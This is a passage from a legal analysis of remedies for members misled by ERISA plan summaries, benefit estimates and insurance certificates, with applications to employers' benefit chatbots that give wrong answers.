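But the test in *Mertens* is historical, and the two sides disagree over what the Court excluded. The members had pointed out that equity courts used to award money against trustees and their accomplices. The Court answered that what an equity court could award in a particular case did not matter. Judge Jones reads this as excluding compensation for losses generally. The Department of Justice reads it as excluding legal remedies that equity courts happened to award in trust cases, but not a remedy that developed in equity and existed only there.

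The department's reading fits the phrase "typically available in equity" better, because equity courts routinely made trustees pay for breaches of trust. Its historical account cites old court decisions but relies heavily on Samuel Bray, a legal scholar who also filed the *Brief of Samuel L. Bray, as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2026). Jones's argument from section 409 is harder to answer. The department describes subsection (a)(3) as a "safety net" for violations that the rest of the statute does not adequately remedy. That explains why Congress might have wanted surcharge there, but not why it provided it so indirectly.

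### The cases before the courts in 2026

The Supreme Court agreed to consider this question in *LaRue v. DeWolff, Boberg & Associates* (2008) but did not decide it, and in 2024 it declined to hear *Rose*, which also raised it. In April 2026 it asked for the government's views on *Jerry Aldridge, et al., Petitioners v. Regions Bank* (2025), according to the docket.

The government replied on August 31 that the Sixth Circuit was wrong about surcharge but that the Court should not take the case. Ruby Tuesday's plans were "top-hat" plans, which are open only to senior or highly paid employees. Congress exempted such plans from ERISA's fiduciary rules because it thought these employees could negotiate for themselves. The Court would first have to decide whether Regions Bank counted as a fiduciary, and the answer might be of little use to members of ordinary plans. The government suggested waiting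 for a more typical case.

*Aramark* is more typical in that it concerns ordinary health plans. Aramark, a food-services company, pays for its employees' medical care itself and hired the insurer Aetna to process the claims. It alleges that Aetna paid millions of dollars in claims it should have refused and kept undisclosed fees. Surcharge came up because the contract requires arbitration unless a dispute involves "any other form of equitable relief". Aetna therefore argued that Aramark was asking for ordinary damages, while Aramark argued that its claim was equitable.

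In December 2025 the three-judge panel sided with Aramark. It considered itself bound by *Gearlds v. Entergy* (2013), in which the Fifth Circuit had accepted *Amara*'s discussion of surcharge. In April 2026 the full court vacated the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case (Fifth Circuit, *Aramark Services, Incorporated Group Health Plan v. Aetna Life Insurance Company*, 2026). Unlike a panel, the full court can overrule *Gearlds*. On the day the government filed its brief in *Aldridge*, the Labor Department asked to file a late brief supporting surcharge, according to *Government To High Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

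The full court heard argument in September. The judges seemed skeptical of Aetna's attempt to force arbitration, according to Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Tough On Aetna's Bid To Arbitrate Aramark Suit*. Their skepticism does not necessarily mean they favor surcharge, since Judge Jones rejects surcharge but agreed with the panel that the contract did not require an arbitrator to decide whether the claim was equitable.

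Neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Supreme Court is known to have ruled by early December 2026. The question is also before the Third Circuit in a suit against Johnson & Johnson, in which Lewandowski submitted the government's *Aldridge* brief (*FRAP 28(j) Letter of Supplemental Authority*, 2026).

### What this means for a wrong summary

*Aldridge* concerns a bank's handling of a trust, and *Aramark* concerns an insurer's handling of claims. Neither involves a misleading summary, but a member misled by one has to sue under the same subsection of ERISA. A ruling that "equitable relief" never includes surcharge would therefore also apply to a claim over a false booklet.

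For now, the result depends on where the case is heard. Suppose a national employer sends the same SPD to all its employees, and two members act on what colleagues tell them about it. A federal court in Florida can award the first member $27,000 in surcharge. A federal court in Tennessee has to follow *Aldridge*, so the second member would need estoppel or reformation and would probably get nothing. *Amara*'s remarks on estoppel and reformation are also dicta, though *Rose* and *Aldridge* reject only surcharge.

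The split could matter even more for generated summaries. When an employer's chatbot leaves out the cap, reformation will usually fail for lack of fraud. A transcript can help the employee argue estoppel, but the employer may respond that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable because it came with a warning to check the plan. Estoppel claims are also stronger when they rest on a false promise rather than an omission. If the chatbot accurately answered a question about choosing a surgeon and never mentioned the cap, a court may have no statement to enforce.

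Surcharge avoids that difficulty because it depends on the fiduciary's conduct. The member could argue that a prudent administrator would have tested the chatbot on questions about out-of-network hospitals, or corrected it after earlier complaints. But the claim would have to be against a fiduciary. Under *Mertens*, a software company that supplied the chatbot but had no fiduciary role would not owe the member compensation under subsection (a)(3), even if its model caused the error.

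## Benefit figures produced by software and help desks

Employers relied on outside companies and office staff to answer benefit questions long before chatbots existed. A website might estimate a member's pension, or a clerk might explain what will happen to her health cover. Because each answer is given to one member about her own benefits, a mistake in it is more like an error in an AI-generated summary than a mistake in a booklet is. Between 2018 and 2021, federal appeals courts decided three cases brought by members who lost money because of such mistakes. The decisions depended largely on whether the answer was a fiduciary's work or a clerk's. None of the cases had gone to trial, so the facts below are largely the members' version.

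### Twelve estimates based on the wrong salary

Stephen Bafford and Evelyn Wilson joined the defense company Northrop Grumman in the late 1980s and left eleven years later for TRW. Northrop bought TRW in 2002, and they became Northrop employees again. Their original Northrop pension depended on years of service and on average pay in their three best-paid years. For people who had left and come back, the plan counted only pay from their first period of employment.

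A committee administered the plan and paid a vendor, Hewitt (now Alight Solutions), to produce pension estimates. Hewitt used the higher salaries from the second period. Bafford received twelve statements between 2010 and 2016, all showing about $2,100 a month, according to *Bafford v. Northrop Grumman Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2022). Asking again did not help him, because each statement repeated the same mistake. Repeating a question to a chatbot doesn't help an employee either if every answer comes from the same faulty data.

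Wilson retired in 2014 and Bafford in 2016, and at first the plan paid them the estimated amounts. Then the committee changed vendors, and an audit found the error. Bafford's pension fell from $2,114.41 a month to $807.89. Wilson's fell from $1,630.11 to $768.59, according to Judge Christen's 2024 opinion in *Bafford v. Administrative Committee of the Northrop Grumman Pension Plan*. An earlier opinion puts the lower figure at $823.93. The plan also told Wilson to repay more than $35,000.

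### Why the miscalculation was not a fiduciary breach

In *Stephen Bafford v. Northrop Grumman Corp.* (2021), the retirees argued that the committee had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to make sure Hewitt's figures were right. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected this argument in an opinion by Judge Smith.

A company can be a fiduciary for some tasks and not for others, so a court must look at what it was doing when it made the mistake. A fiduciary's work involves discretion. A Labor Department bulletin from the 1970s classed calculating benefits and preparing reports about them as "ministerial", or clerical, when the person doing it follows rules that others have made. Hewitt was applying a formula it had not written, so Smith held that it was not acting as a fiduciary, and that the committee could not breach a fiduciary duty by failing to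 supervise clerical work. The First Circuit had reached a similar result in *Livick v. Gillette* (2008), after a human resources officer and an online estimator both overstated a laid-off employee's pension and he turned down another job.

This limits the previous section's argument that a prudent administrator would have tested its chatbot. In the Ninth Circuit, that argument fails if the chatbot was only doing arithmetic.

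The line between calculation and judgment is less clear than the opinion suggests. The retirees alleged that Hewitt had written its own summaries of the plan's provisions and calculated benefits from them. If so, the mistake may have begun when someone condensed the plan and left out the special rule for returning employees. Deciding what a summary can leave out takes judgment. Smith answered that the calculation was still clerical, which is true but doesn't address the summaries Hewitt allegedly used.

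### Suing the vendor for negligence

The retirees had also sued Hewitt under California law for professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation. The trial court dismissed both claims as preempted by ERISA, but Smith revived them.

The Ninth Circuit asks whether a claim interferes with a relationship that ERISA regulates, such as the one between a plan and its members or between an employer and its employees. A negligence claim against an outside company does not interfere with such a relationship, and the court had already allowed one against an actuary in *Paulsen v. CNF* (2009). Smith added that it would be inconsistent with ERISA's purpose to hold that Hewitt was not a fiduciary and also bar the state claims, because the retirees would have no remedy regardless of the merits of their claims.

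The Sixth Circuit accepted that gap in *Aldridge*. The defendant was a bank that oversaw a trust, so the two decisions do not directly conflict, but they show how differently courts approach the problem. If the knee patient had read the false sentence in a vendor's chatbot in California, she could at least try to sue the vendor for negligence.

She would still have to win her case, because Smith decided only that ERISA did not block the retirees' claims. Bloomberg Law's *Alight Dismissed From Northrop Grumman Pension Calculation Suit* (2022) reported that the trial judge declined to hear those claims in April 2022 for lack of jurisdiction. The retirees then refiled them in state court.

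### The duty to send an accurate statement

One claim against the committee survived. It relied on ERISA's requirement that an administrator send a pension benefit statement to any member who asks in writing, not on fiduciary duty. Smith held that a typed online request can count as writing.

With the case back before it, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled that ERISA required a statement but not a correct one. The penalty for failing to answer a request is up to $110 a day, so it grows with the delay, while the harm from a wrong figure depends on the size of the error. The court concluded that Congress had late statements in mind, not inaccurate ones.

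Christen and two colleagues reversed that ruling in May 2024. They held that the statute requires a statement of the benefits a member has earned under the plan, and that a figure calculated by substantially misapplying the plan's formula does not meet that requirement. *The ERISA Edit*, a newsletter from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, notes that no appeals court had decided the question before.

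The trial judge was right that the penalty is a poor measure of the loss. At the maximum rate, a year of penalties comes to $40,150, about two and a half times the roughly $15,700 a year that the correction cost Bafford. A judge could also award nothing, and the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal to impose any penalty in *Christensen v. Qwest* (2006), where the administrator had made an honest mistake.

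Northrop and the retirees agreed to settle in October 2025, a year before the date set for trial. Their notice to the court did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Pension Board, Workers Strike Deal in Long-Running Suit* (2025).

### A clerk's advice and two booklets

Frank DeRogatis operated heavy machinery in New York and belonged to a union with separate pension and health funds. In January 2011, he learned that he had lung cancer. His wife, Emily, could receive about $1,076 a month for life if he retired before he died, but would get $787 if he died first.

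In March an administrator at the health fund's office sent Frank a letter about his options and enclosed the pension fund's SPD, citing the section on survivors' benefits. Emily later acknowledged that she had not read the letter closely. In August she went to the same office with Frank's retirement application, which still lacked some supporting documents. A claims specialist advised her not to file it, telling her that the couple would lose their health benefits if Frank retired before turning 62 without a disability award.

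The specialist did not mention that although Frank would have stopped earning new health cover, he had already earned cover until April 2012. Emily thought his cover would end immediately, so she held the application back. Frank died in September, and she sued both funds.

The trial court ruled for the funds because the office staff were clerks. The Second Circuit's *In re DeRogatis* (2018) rejected that reason. Emily had sued the trustees who administered the funds, and under the Supreme Court's *Varity v. Howe* (1996), administrators act as fiduciaries when they answer members' questions about a plan. They can answer through a printed booklet or a clerk. The clerk does not become a fiduciary, but the trustees remain responsible for the answer. The Labor Department's bulletin had listed "advising participants of their rights and options" as clerical work, but the Second Circuit read that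 as a guide to the clerk's own liability.

An administrator can be responsible for a wrong answer without having breached its duty. For honest mistakes, the Second Circuit applies a test from *Estate of Becker v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), under which the administrator breaches its duty if its agent misleads a member on a point that the SPD also leaves unclear. In that case, a benefits counselor told a terminally ill employee that she could retire any time she liked. Kodak's SPD did not make clear that she would lose her pension if she died before the first of the following month, and she died before that date.

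The pension fund passed this test. Its SPD described what a spouse receives when a member dies before retiring, and allowed late applications only if the member was "still alive as of the date the application is received". Emily lost her claim against that fund even assuming the staff had misinformed her.

The health fund's SPD ran to 156 pages without a table of contents or an index, and most of it was arranged alphabetically, with no entry for retirement. It used "benefit period" both for the months in which a member earns cover and for the later months in which he receives it. Under one sentence, an early retiree's cover ended with his "benefit period", which could therefore mean either of two dates. That sentence also appeared under a small subheading that seemed to belong to another local union. The court revived Emily's claim against the health fund.

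That sentence might have passed a check for faithfulness, since on one reading it matched the plan. The Second Circuit applied a harder standard by asking whether a member could work out the answer from it. Emily's revived claim also had to be for surcharge, because a health fund can't enroll anyone in a pension. Her claim would therefore probably fail in the circuits that reject that remedy.

### Life insurance at 52 times the salary

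Kathleen Sullivan earned $18,600 a year at the New York Telephone Company, a predecessor of Verizon, until 1978. In June 2011 the Verizon Benefits Center, which Aon Hewitt ran for Verizon, sent her a worksheet on Verizon letterhead offering life insurance worth "1 x Pay", which it listed as $679,700.

Aon Hewitt had coded Sullivan's annual pay as weekly pay. In July one of its employees wrote to a colleague that the insurance amount seemed high and asked whether the software could be wrong. The colleague looked up Sullivan's salary and replied that the insurance was correct, but the salary he found, $970,920, was the result of the coding error.

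Sullivan was surprised too, and called the center several times. On one call in December, a representative confirmed the amount four times. Her daughter, Kristine Sullivan-Mestecky, took her in rent-free, paid off her debts and went on unpaid leave to care for her. Sullivan died in November 2012. Her daughter claimed $582,600, the promised amount reduced for age, but the insurer, Prudential, paid $11,400.

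That was all the plan owed, because its terms based the benefit on annual salary. In *Sullivan-Mestecky v. Verizon* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the daughter's claim for benefits under the plan. But it let her pursue Verizon for equitable relief, and found her allegations sufficient for each of the three remedies discussed in *Amara*.

To succeed on estoppel, she had to show a promise and extraordinary circumstances. The court found the promise in the worksheet and later mailings. It could not treat the phone calls as the promise, because oral promises are unenforceable under ERISA, but it counted them toward the extraordinary circumstances, along with the size of the error and Aon Hewitt's failure to investigate. It held that gross negligence can be enough to establish extraordinary circumstances, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

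Reformation was available for a similar reason. In the previous section's table, the knee patient gets nothing under reformation when the administrator was merely careless. But the Second Circuit accepted that "fraud" has a broader meaning in equity and doesn't require intent, so very serious carelessness may sometimes qualify.

On surcharge, the court said that the daughter could seek the value of the promised policy, because people who think they are insured don't buy cover elsewhere. That reasoning suits someone who passed up cover they could have bought, but it is weak in Sullivan because a retired telephone worker probably could not have afforded a $679,700 policy. The daughter's more obvious losses were her wages, the debts she paid and the cost of supporting her mother. Estoppel better justifies awarding the full sum, because it holds Verizon to its promise.

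Verizon argued that the mistakes were Aon Hewitt's. The court replied that Verizon was performing a fiduciary function when it arranged for Aon Hewitt to answer Sullivan's questions, and it attributed the vendor's gross negligence to Verizon. Prudential, which had sent Sullivan a single letter, had no duty to check Verizon's work. The court awarded no money and returned the claim against Verizon to the trial court.

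### Calculating and advising

| Claim | Source of the wrong answer | Official documents | Fiduciary claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bafford and Wilson against Northrop's committee | A vendor's pension estimates | The plan had the right formula, and the estimates warned that actual benefits might vary | Failed |
| DeRogatis against the pension fund | Office staff | A clear SPD, which staff had sent with a section reference | Failed |
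| DeRogatis against the health fund | Office staff | An unclear SPD | Could continue |
| Sullivan-Mestecky against Verizon | A vendor's software, mailings and phone staff | Accurate terms that the staff never pointed out | Could continue |

Bafford and Sullivan were both misled because a vendor's system used the wrong salary. Smith acknowledged that the Second Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about clerical vendors, but he also noted that the facts differed. The Northrop retirees had not alleged that they consulted benefits counselors, and he agreed that such consultations would be fiduciary work.

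That difference was fairly small. By the second appeal, according to Christen, the retirees were saying that the website had told them to phone for their statements, and that they had called and given their retirement dates. Their fiduciary claim was already over by then. Sullivan's calls helped her daughter because she questioned the figure and a person assured her that it was right. A member who trusts an estimate therefore has a weaker case than one who questions it. This makes some sense, since Sullivan's questions gave Verizon a chance to find the error, but it does little for the people who are easiest to mislead.

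### A benefits chatbot from a vendor

None of these courts was considering a language model, so applying their reasoning to one involves some guesswork. A chatbot that sends an employee's retirement date to a pension calculator and reports the result is doing what Hewitt did. If it answers her questions about whether to retire now or wait, and what happens to her health insurance, it is doing what the claims specialist did for Emily DeRogatis. A chatbot can do both in one conversation, and a court would then have to work out which answer caused the loss.

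Both circuits treat issuing an SPD as a fiduciary function even though a booklet has no discretion. That weakens the argument a vendor could make that software can do only clerical work because it has no discretion. A model that reads the plan and selects which conditions to mention also seems closer to a counselor than to a formula. If it tells a returning Northrop employee that "your pension is based on your three best-paid years" and omits the rule about the first period of employment, it has misled the employee before anyone has calculated anything.

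Chat messages may also trigger the duty to send a pension statement. Smith defined a written request as words that someone deliberately records in visual form, so typing "how much pension have I earned so far?" in a chat window seems to qualify. A substantially wrong reply could then expose the administrator to daily penalties. The administrator might respond that the chatbot gave a forecast rather than a statement of benefits already earned. Northrop's committee made a similar argument, and according to Miller & Chevalier, it raised factual questions that the appeals court left for later.

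Stored conversations could make gross negligence easier to prove. Sullivan's daughter had recorded calls and an internal email as evidence. An employer with a chatbot may have thousands of transcripts, including some in which a member types "that can't be right" and the chatbot repeats the figure. If nobody reads them, a court could find that the employer had the same warning as Verizon. An employer would be sensible to pass such conversations to someone who can check the original payroll records, since rechecking the database would have returned the same $970,920 salary for Sullivan.

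Whom a member can sue depends on how the court classifies the answer. If it was clerical, the Ninth Circuit would protect the administrator from a fiduciary claim but allow a negligence suit against the vendor. If it was fiduciary, the administrator is the better party to sue, and the vendor may argue that the Ninth Circuit's ruling on state law covers only companies with no fiduciary role. The Second Circuit's approach avoids some of this difficulty, because the vendor's carelessness can count against the administrator even if the vendor did only clerical work. A member who isn't sure how the court will classify the answer should probably plead both claims, as Bafford and Wilson did.

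### Whether an accurate SPD protects the plan

Emily DeRogatis's loss to the pension fund suggests that a correct SPD may protect a plan whose chatbot gives a wrong answer, but the SPD has to be clear on the exact point the member asked about. The Second Circuit also noted that, six months before Frank died, the staff had sent the couple a copy with the relevant section marked. The court left open what should happen when a member neither knew nor should have known what the SPD said. The Sixth Circuit had already held, in *Krohn v. Huron Memorial Hospital* (1999), that sending an SPD did not excuse a careless answer four years later.

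Verizon tried this defense and failed. Its agents had repeatedly told Sullivan directly that she had the insurance, and had never referred her to the terms that would have corrected the error. The plan also incorporated "enrollment materials, and other such communications" that Verizon approved, including the worksheet. The Second Circuit treated that clause as a reason the plan documents were unclear. An employer whose plan has similar wording should review it before launching a chatbot, because a member could argue that approved answers are among those communications.

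A chatbot that quotes the relevant passage and links to it would put the plan in roughly the pension fund's position. A notice at the bottom of the screen telling members to consult the SPD is weaker, because it leaves them to find the passage. Neither helps much if the SPD is as confusing as the health fund's. Employers with confusing SPDs have the most reason to offer a chatbot but are the least likely to be able to use the SPD as a defense.

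It is fair to argue that clear documents should prevail, since plans might stop answering questions if every clerk's mistake could cost them money. But the clerk in the vestibule would have had to find the right page of the right booklet while Emily waited. A chatbot can include that page with every answer at little cost, so an employer has less excuse for leaving it out. In the Air Canada case, the Canadian tribunal gave little weight to the airline's similar defense that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website.

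A tool that gives personal benefit figures should show its inputs, because a member can't learn from even a perfect SPD which salary the vendor used. Seeing "Annual pay: $970,920" would have alerted Sullivan at once. Bafford might have noticed a problem if he had seen both the years used to calculate his average and the rule for returning employees. Showing the inputs would also help the plan. In *Christensen*, the Eighth Circuit counted it against the retiree that he could have found the error by reading his estimate more carefully.

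## Insurance certificates that promise more than the policy

Because an SPD is not part of the plan under ERISA, a member misled by one usually has to win a special remedy. But under state insurance law, when an insurer gives employees a certificate describing their cover, many state courts enforce the certificate itself, even if the policy provides less.

### Group policies and the employee's certificate

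In group insurance, an insurer sells an employer or association one master policy that covers the group's members. The employer keeps the master policy. Each employee receives a certificate listing the benefits and main limits, and often pays part of the premium through payroll deductions. Several states require insurers to provide these certificates. *Amara*'s contrary rule now applies to most private employers' plans, but state law still governs group coverage outside ERISA, such as insurance for government employees.

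Courts in several states have followed the Supreme Court of California's *Humphrey v. Equitable Life Assur. Soc.* (1967). Edgar Humphrey had $14,000 of life insurance through his job at Pacific Gas and Electric. Severe emphysema forced him to stop work in July 1962, and when his paid leave ran out that December, he went on unpaid sick leave. He retired on July 1, 1963, after a personnel manager came to his home to discuss it, and died eight weeks later. Equitable paid his widow, Pearl, $1,000.

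Humphrey's certificate dealt with retirement and disability in separate clauses. An employee who stopped work to retire kept his insurance "at the reduced amount", by then $1,000. An employee who stopped work because of disability kept his insurance for up to a year. Neither clause addressed a disabled employee who retired before his year was up. The court read the clauses as independent, so Humphrey still had his full $14,000 when he died. The master policy reduced the insurance of anyone who stopped work because of retirement, and the court assumed this would have defeated the widow's claim. It awarded her the other $13,000 anyway, less any premiums her husband would have owed.

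Equitable pointed out that Humphrey knew about the smaller sum, because his employer had mentioned it in a letter and three company officials had brought him a $1,000 policy along with a wallet. The court replied that he had not waived his rights by accepting the policy. That answer is technical, but the result seems fair. The employer's rules allowed up to a year of unpaid leave, so Humphrey might have stayed on leave until December and had full cover when he died, under any reading of the policy. The personnel manager testified that he usually described the $1,000 policy as something a retiring employee "gains".

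Sherri Fittro's dispute with her insurer came from a badly condensed sentence in her insurance certificate. A car accident in 1981 left Fittro, a grocery clerk, quadriplegic. Her employer's master policy with Lincoln National extended a disabled person's medical cover "for not longer than 12 months after the date of termination". Under her certificate, that person would remain eligible "providing he remains totally disabled for a period of 12 months following termination". This wording turned a time limit into a qualifying period. Read without the policy, it meant that cover would continue for as long as the disability lasted, up to the policy's overall limit of $250,000.

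Lincoln paid $45,920 over 13 months, then stopped when Fittro took a data-entry job, typing one key at a time with a pencil strapped to her hand. It argued that her cover would have ended by September 1983 anyway. In *Fittro v. Lincoln National Life Ins. Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court of Washington held that the certificate controlled, so she could keep her medical cover for as long as she remained disabled and paid the premiums.

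This kind of error could easily get past a quick check for faithfulness, because the phrases "12 months" and "totally disabled" appear in both texts and only the relation between them changed. The certificate in *Martin v. Oklahoma Farmers Union* (Supreme Court of Oklahoma, 1981) contained a cruder error. The master policy excluded death from "suicide or any self-inflicted injury", but the certificate said "suicide or any attempt threat". Bobby Martin had shot himself by accident, so his estate could recover only under the certificate's wording, and the court enforced it. The court limited its ruling to certificates that offer broader cover than the policy, so an insurer could not use it to enforce a certificate that offered less.

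### The Arkansas drill-press case

*Standard of America Life Insurance Company v. Humphreys* (Supreme Court of Arkansas, 1975) is easily confused with the California case because of its name, but it had the opposite result. James Humphreys died at work when a hydraulic drill press exploded. His certificate listed $7,000 for accidental death. It excluded work-related deaths only if the schedule of benefits limited cover to accidents outside work, and the schedule in his certificate had no such limit.

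The restriction was in the employer's application, which the insurer had attached to the master policy. According to the insurer, the employer had bought this cheaper cover because workers' compensation already paid for deaths on the job. The court looked first to the master policy, and Humphreys's widow received nothing from the insurer. The certificate was, by its own wording, "subject to" the master policy and "merely evidence" of the insurance. The court also treated the employer as the employee's agent, so it attributed the employer's knowledge of the policy to Humphreys.

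That last step is a harsh legal fiction, since nothing in the opinion suggests that he ever saw the application. But a careful reader could at least tell from his certificate that a work exclusion might apply, whereas nothing in Fittro's indicated a 12-month limit. This difference does not fully reconcile the cases, because the California court also had a "merely evidence" clause before it and refused to treat it as decisive.

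Each court also believed it was in the majority. The California judges found that the weight of authority favored the certificate, and eight years later the Arkansas judges cited the "great weight of authority" for the master policy. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Marlin v. Wetzel County Board of Education* (2002) later described the certificate rule as the majority one in a footnote.

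The most prominent authority on the other side is *Boseman* (1937), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a certificate was not part of the insurance contract. But the certificate in *Boseman* did not differ from the policy, as the California Court of Appeal pointed out in *Cross v. Mutual Benefit Life Ins. Co.* (1985). The dispute was over which state's law applied.

### Drafting, ambiguity and expectations

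The simplest reason to enforce the certificate is that the insurer wrote both documents and gave the employee only the certificate. The Supreme Court of California thought that an insurer that chooses the certificate's language cannot complain that it fails to express what the parties meant. The statutes that require certificates also support enforcement, because a certificate with wrong information defeats the statutes' purpose. An employee who knew about a gap in cover could buy more insurance elsewhere.

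Courts also read unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, a common rule in contract law called *contra proferentem*. In *Humphrey*, the rule was a fallback for any doubt about how the certificate's retirement and disability clauses fit together. In *Fittro*, the court treated Lincoln's two texts as parts of one contract, so it extended the rule to a conflict between them, even if each was clear by itself. It gave Fittro the broader of the two terms.

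The extension works only if the certificate is part of the contract, which the Arkansas court denied. A court therefore can't use the rule on ambiguity to decide which document governs. It has to decide that on other grounds before it has two contract terms to compare.

A related doctrine protects a policyholder's reasonable expectations. In its mild form, a court reads insurance documents as an ordinary buyer would, as the Supreme Court of Washington did with Fittro's certificate. In its strong form, which fewer courts accept, a buyer can receive the cover they reasonably expected even if careful study of the policy would have shown that they did not have it. An insurer's description of the cover is good evidence of what a buyer expected. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia applied similar reasoning to marketing in *Romano* (1987), which it quotes in *Marlin*. If an insurer gives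 a member of a group policy promotional material that it knows or should know the member will rely on, a court resolves any conflict with the master policy in the member's favor.

Enforcing the certificate as a contract also removes the need to prove reliance. John Lee put his certificate in a lock box without learning what it covered. A car accident later disabled him permanently, and he claimed the disability benefit listed in the certificate. The master policy had no disability cover, and the insurer then discovered that it had sent the wrong form to every employee in the group. In *Life Insurance Co. of North America v. John A. Lee* (1975), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied Tennessee law and held the insurer to the certificate.

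This could be called a windfall, since Lee had been paying $7.25 a month and the cover in his certificate would have cost $7.75. But the employees had done nothing to cause the mistake, and the insurer had many months to find it by reading a single certificate.

The court in *Cross* went further still. Robbie Cross's master policy excluded illnesses she already had. California law banned such exclusions when an employer switched insurers, but the insurer had issued the policy to a trust in Rhode Island, which put it outside the ban. The certificate, however, named Cross's California employer as the policyholder. Few employees would notice that line, let alone base a decision on it, but the court held the insurer to the mistake and applied California law.

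### "Subject to the policy" and the duty to read

Insurers have two main answers. The certificate itself refers readers to the master policy, and the law generally expects people to read their contracts.

In *Prudential Insurance Company of America v. Clauson* (1961), Judge Aldrich of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered the reference to the master policy. Clauson, a Chrysler dealer, received a certificate for $50,000 of life insurance and paid premiums on that amount. After he died, Prudential checked his sales and found that he had qualified for only $30,000. Prudential and Chrysler had secretly agreed to check the figures only of dealers who died in the first year, so Prudential would have kept the higher premium if Clauson had lived.

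Aldrich refused to let the words "subject in every respect to the Group Policy" turn the certificate into "Now you see it, now you don't". But he suggested that the master policy might be able to fill gaps in a certificate, even though it can't contradict the certificate's positive statements without notice. This compromise makes sense because every summary has gaps, and it explains part of the Arkansas result. It helps less with a statement like "water damage is covered", where the reader can't see that anything is missing.

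Under the duty to read, a court presumes that a policyholder knows what the policy contains. That presumption is hard to apply to someone who never received the policy. Lincoln kept a copy of Fittro's master policy in its local office, but the Supreme Court of Washington thought it "too great a burden" to expect an employee to obtain it and compare it with the certificate before any claim had arisen. An employee with both documents could now ask an AI model to compare them in a minute or so, which makes that reason somewhat weaker than it was in 1988, though the master policy may still be difficult to obtain.

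### Certificates for businesses

A different kind of certificate is common in construction. A property owner who hires a contractor often wants the contractor's liability insurance to protect the owner too, as an "additional insured". The contractor's insurance agent or broker sends the owner a certificate as proof, usually on a form from ACORD, an industry standards body. The form lists the policies, their dates and their limits, and includes a prominent notice that the certificate is for information only and "confers no rights upon the certificate holder".

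Agents sometimes add the owner's name to the certificate but forget to ask the insurer for the endorsement that would add the owner to the policy. In *Marlin*, a school board hired a contractor to renovate a high school in Wetzel County, and the contract required the contractor to have the board added to its policies. The agent issued a certificate naming the board but, according to the insurer, Commercial Union, never told the company. Workers later sued the board over asbestos dust, and Commercial Union refused to defend it.

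West Virginia generally does not let estoppel extend insurance beyond a policy's terms, because an insurer should not have to pay for a risk it charged no premium for. An exception applies if the insurer or its agent misrepresented the cover when the policy began, and this prevented someone from obtaining the cover they wanted. The state's Supreme Court of Appeals applied this exception to the board, even though the agent's mistake was innocent. It reversed the trial judge's ruling that the disclaimer left the board no reasonable expectation of cover, but hardly explained why the disclaimer did not matter.

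### T-Mobile and the agent's certificate

The Supreme Court of Washington explains this most fully in *T-Mobile USA Inc. v. Selective Insurance Company of America* (2019). T-Mobile Northeast, a subsidiary of T-Mobile USA, hired a contractor to build a cell tower on a New York City rooftop. The contractor's policy from Selective automatically covered any company the contractor had agreed in writing to add. That included T-Mobile Northeast but not T-Mobile USA, which had no contract with the contractor.

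Over about seven years, Selective's agent nevertheless issued certificates listing "T-Mobile USA Inc., its Subsidiaries and Affiliates" as an additional insured. The building's owner sued T-Mobile USA for damage connected with the construction. Selective refused to defend T-Mobile USA, which paid for its own defense until the owner dropped it from the case and named the subsidiary instead. T-Mobile USA then sued Selective. The Ninth Circuit asked Washington's highest court whether such a certificate binds an insurer despite the disclaimer.

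The answer depended first on whether the agent had authority to speak for Selective. An agent has actual authority if the principal, here the insurer, has granted it. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

The Ninth Circuit had already found that the agent had apparent authority. Selective had appointed the agent, the agent had signed the certificates as Selective's "Authorized Representative", and Selective had never objected to them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *T-Mobile USA Inc v. Selective Insurance Company of America* (2017), Selective's written agreement with the agent also allowed it to issue certificates. Since 1933, Washington has held insurers to what their agents represent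 with actual or apparent authority, even when the agents disobeyed private instructions.

Selective argued that T-Mobile USA could not reasonably have relied on the certificate, because it had approved the form of its subsidiary's contract and knew it was not a party to that contract. The majority answered that a reasonable belief in the agent's authority "necessarily" made reliance on the certificate reasonable. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because a customer can reasonably believe a bank clerk is allowed to read out account balances and still have good reason to doubt a particular balance.

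The majority then considered the disclaimer. The certificate stated that T-Mobile USA was an additional insured, but also that nothing in the certificate changed the policy. Courts commonly prefer specific wording to general wording, and the agent had written in the statement about T-Mobile USA, while the disclaimer was preprinted on the form. The majority reasoned that if the disclaimer prevailed, the certificate would have no informational value and would only "set a trap".

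That overstates the point, because information can be useful without a guarantee. A bus timetable helps passengers even though the bus company won't pay for a missed appointment. The majority's argument about incentives is better. An insurer that has to honor its agents' statements has a reason to make sure they are true, and it can seek compensation from an agent who got one wrong. An insurers' association warned that companies might stop authorizing certificates altogether. The majority saw this as an attack on the 1933 rule itself.

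Justice Madsen dissented, calling the result "a windfall" because T-Mobile USA, a large company with experience of insurance, had neither bargained nor paid for this cover. She accepted that someone might have a claim if an insurer's agent had failed to obtain insurance that a contract required. The school board in *Marlin* was in that position. Her distinction is persuasive because the board lost protection it had bargained for, while T-Mobile USA gained protection by accident.

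The majority also had to distinguish its own decision in *Postlewait* (1986), which resembles the leaking-pipe case. A crane owner leased its cranes to a construction company, received certificates showing that the company had insured them, and cancelled its own policy. Arson then damaged a crane. The company's insurance covered only the company's losses, and the crane owner lost its case against the insurer. The certificates had come from a broker who did not represent the insurer, and nothing in them described the crane owner as insured. What they stated was accurate, but they omitted that the policy did not cover the crane owner's losses, which the owner needed to know before cancelling its own policy.

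### States that hold the reader to the policy

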